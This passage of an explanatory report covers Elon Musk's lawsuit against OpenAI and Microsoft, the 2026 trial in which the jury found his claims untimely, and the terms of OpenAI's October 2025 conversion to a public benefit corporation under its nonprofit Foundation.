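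Volokh's second post on The Volokh Conspiracy reported that Musk could go to trial against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment, and against Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty. The judge had thrown out his claims against Microsoft for interfering with a contract and for unjust enrichment. Volokh declined to give an opinion on the case and said only that readers might be interested in the ruling. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, but the judge had written only that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive.

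Much of the ruling concerned standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* had warned that Musk might lack it. Traditionally, only a state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, a rule meant to protect charities from lawsuits by anyone who disliked what they did. But California's courts had gradually allowed people with a special interest in a trust to sue as well. In one case the judge relied on, a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA was allowed to sue when the university did not appoint a qualified surgeon. The judge held that Musk, as a donor, had the same right.

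OpenAI's second objection was that Musk had given up any legal interest in much of the money before it arrived, because he had donated it through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately, the firm becomes the legal owner, and the donor can only advise where the money goes. The judge disagreed with OpenAI because Musk had used his right to advise and the funds had followed his advice. She also thought that under OpenAI's rule, only officials could enforce a large number of charitable trusts.

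The judge left the trust's purpose to be decided at trial. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. OpenAI said he had simply supported its mission. This was difficult for both sides because the conditions and the mission were nearly the same in 2016, so a donor had little reason to spell out the conditions.

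Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, which lets a court order someone to give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep at another person's expense, even without a formal contract. The claim could go ahead against OpenAI but failed against Microsoft, because Musk had not shown that any benefit passed directly from him to Microsoft. He could still pursue his claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

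Volokh's posts are legal reporting. No article by Reason's own staff on the lawsuit, the bid or the verdict was found, so the magazine has no known position on whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk.

### A trial decided on dates

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

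Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages, to be paid to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*, a hostile commentary in Public Notice, reports that three weeks before the trial he changed his mind about who should receive the money. OpenAI's lawyers complained that he was trying to change the public story of his lawsuit.

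On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she adopted the jury's conclusion and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding.

The deadline had been an issue from the start, although Volokh doesn't mention it in either post. Musk had three years to sue for fraud and two for unjust enrichment, starting when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Since he filed the federal suit in August 2024, the fraud claim would be late if he knew enough before August 2021. The judge had declined in both 2025 and 2026 to settle the point without a trial.

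OpenAI had considerable evidence that Musk knew about its capped-profit company. Altman sent him draft terms for the company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

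Musk replied that these disclosures had hidden the extent of the change. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", yet under the cap the charity would share in the returns only after "north of $250 billion" had gone to others. OpenAI had also moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property out of the charity, and nothing in the evidence suggested that Altman had told him. Musk said he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment. This reasonably explains why he did not know everything, but given what he wrote in 2020, it is less convincing as an explanation of why he did not know enough to start asking questions. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury thought he was aware of the restructuring plans by 2021.

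The Decoder (2026) published the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had broken it. Musk called the result a technicality and wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when. Microsoft welcomed the decision, saying that the facts and the timeline had "long been clear". The jury's answer supports Microsoft on the timeline, but it does not clear OpenAI of the accusation, and Musk had no basis for treating it as proved.

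A deadline is more than a technicality in a case like this one, because investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI while Musk waited, and undoing the structure in 2026 would have hurt many people who had promised him nothing. The drawback is that a charity may escape scrutiny because one donor was slow. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purposes.

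Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that he would struggle, since when he should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn those. Murray and Andhov expected any appeal to stay within that narrow issue. The reports from May 2026 show only that Musk intended to appeal, and the status of any appeal as of December 2026 is unclear. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes a July appeal to the same court, but in a separate trade-secrets case. The May verdict did not cover the antitrust and unfair-competition claims that the judge had reserved for a second phase, or OpenAI's counterclaims against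 Musk.

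## The conversion to a public benefit corporation

Musk went to court but failed to stop OpenAI's conversion. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, influenced the outcome much more because they supervise charities and could have sued.

Searches by title words and by the names of Liz Wolfe and Jack Nicastro, a former assistant editor, found no Reason article on the conversion. They did not cover all the magazine's writers on technology and business, so one may exist, but Reason has no known position on the deal. Two Reason articles from autumn 2026 cover OpenAI but are not about who controls it. *OpenAI preaches AI safety. The Australia incident shows what it practices* (2026) contrasted Altman's call at the United Nations for "speedy incident reporting" with a complaint the same day from Australia's prime minister that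 OpenAI had taken too long to disclose a breach. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sam Altman says ‘some bad things’ will happen with AI*, covered Altman's argument that society should weigh AI's risks against its benefits rather than try to regulate away every danger.

### From the first plan to the final deal

Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) recounts that after Altman's return, the new board announced that OpenAI would need far more capital than it had to pursue its mission. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to raise the money. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation of OpenAI used. The nonprofit would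 have lost its power over the business, and the attorneys general would have lost most of theirs, because they supervised the business only through the nonprofit.

Opposition had begun before the announcement. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 12 December. Meta shared Musk's fear that other start-ups would copy the move. The consumer group Public Citizen had been asking both states to investigate since Altman's firing. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, urged the states to block the plan.

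On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told employees that the board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. But OpenAI kept much of its first plan, and the business would still become a public benefit corporation with no limit on what investors could earn. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explained that tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring. OpenAI had not yet settled what "control" would mean in practice.

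It completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general did not endorse the result. They agreed not to object, in return for 20 concessions that OpenAI accepted in writing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the December plan and with the old structure. The main terms are:

- **The charity's stake.** The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.
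- **Microsoft's stake.** Microsoft holds 27%, worth about $135 billion, down from 32.5%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Both stakes imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.
- **Profits.** The cap is gone, and with it the charity's right to everything above it. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* notes that the change also cleared the way for a sale of shares to the public.
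- **Directors.** Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, and so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

That last power would be hard to use if the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, because the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds. However, the Foundation's stake may shrink as the company issues more stock.

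### Delaying a risky model

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars but might help someone make a biological weapon, and the directors are considering a six-month delay.

*What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement, which confirms that the mission came before profit under the old structure. The directors therefore could not release the model to benefit investors. They could consider the revenue lost by withholding it only as money that might have served the mission.

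Under the December 2024 plan, they would have had to balance the public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. They could have delayed the model, but they could probably also have released it. If they had grossly neglected the mission, only shareholders could have sued them, and shareholders would seldom have had reason to complain about a profitable release.

The October 2025 terms restore the old rule for safety and security issues, on which the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk limits. If the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could intervene.

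But the rule is narrower than the old one. If a state proposed a law that forced companies to delay such models, the terms don't explicitly stop OpenAI's directors from considering profit when deciding whether to lobby against it. Not For Private Gain regretted this gap.

A second weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the conversion took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. A director might have to ignore the share price when voting on a model's release and then consider it when voting on a budget. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could do this consistently. The attorneys general required annual training for directors with both roles, and a committee chair who does not sit on the company's board. The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to be less cautious, because it gets more shares if the price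 rises fast enough, and caution might prevent that.

The new terms also leave employees free to walk out, and the threat of a walkout defeated the directors in 2023. Staff whose shares have no cap may have more to lose from a delay.

### Capital and the charity's share

OpenAI's main argument for the change was that it needed the money. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its structure had evolved to pursue the mission against "intense competition from for-profit companies". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told OpenAI's user forum that the restructuring removed the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI, access to computing power, according to the company's account of the talk. Investors had made their funding conditional on the change. This is good evidence that they wanted it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have managed without it, since Microsoft had put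 in more than $13 billion under the profit cap.

Critics saw the conversion as a transfer of wealth from the public to investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the amount in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet *The OpenAI governance transition* notes that the charity's direct share of the old company had reportedly fallen to about 2%, so its 26% stake in the new one can look generous.

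Which view is right depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the details of its caps, so this example uses a hypothetical figure. Suppose the caps allowed all recipients, including the charity with its 2%, to collect a combined $1 trillion, after which all further profit went to the charity. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the charity would get $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the charity would get about $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added, under the new ones. In this example, the old terms become better for the charity once total payouts pass about $1.3 trillion.

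So the charity gave up its claim on the returns from extreme success for a much larger share of the returns from ordinary success. A prudent charity might well accept that trade, but OpenAI had created the cap specifically for the extreme case, in which AGI makes its owners enormously rich. Mowshowitz's complaint is strongest for anyone who takes that prospect as seriously as OpenAI says it does.

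Besides the financial loss, two protections are gone: OpenAI's promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed Not For Private Gain's statement, called this a "poignant loss" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, though he regarded the original proposal as "flagrant misappropriation".

Overall, the group wrote that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission, but that the concessions made it a substantial improvement on the December plan. It welcomed the safety rules and OpenAI's promise to keep following its Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI did not write this promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. The attorneys general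 also won regular meetings with OpenAI's executives and 21 days' notice of any deal that would reduce the Foundation's rights. Their supervision may therefore be more active than before, although it covers less of the business.

Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, addresses his case against "mission guardians" to potential buyers of OpenAI's shares, pointing out that such directors may own little or no stock. His objection is closer to Wolfe's worry about well-intentioned boards than to anything the campaigners wrote. The shareholders' right to dismiss directors partly answers it, but does little if they need 90% of the votes not held by the Foundation.

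### Changes since October 2025

The Foundation had a year to find a second director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The criticism of the overlap is fair, but Christiano is the kind of director Not For Private Gain had asked for, independent and expert in the decisions the Foundation can veto.

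The Foundation has also become very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of that was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, which is tiny compared with the $25 billion it has promised for medical research and for protecting society against AI's risks. But it received its new stake only two months before the year ended, so its 2026 grants will be a better test of its giving.

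OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering on 8 June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) attributed a possible delay to Altman's hopes for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman confirmed that the offering had slipped to 2027 and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). By 1 December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September target of $30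 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

Anyone who buys shares in the offering will have little say over the board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed to a special Class N share that lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. Catherine Bracy, who had campaigned for California to intervene, wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to get involved as well. The share protects the mission if the Foundation needs to sell stock to pay for its grants. But if the Foundation sold its whole stake, it would control the company with no financial interest in it, which is the arrangement Fried warns investors about.
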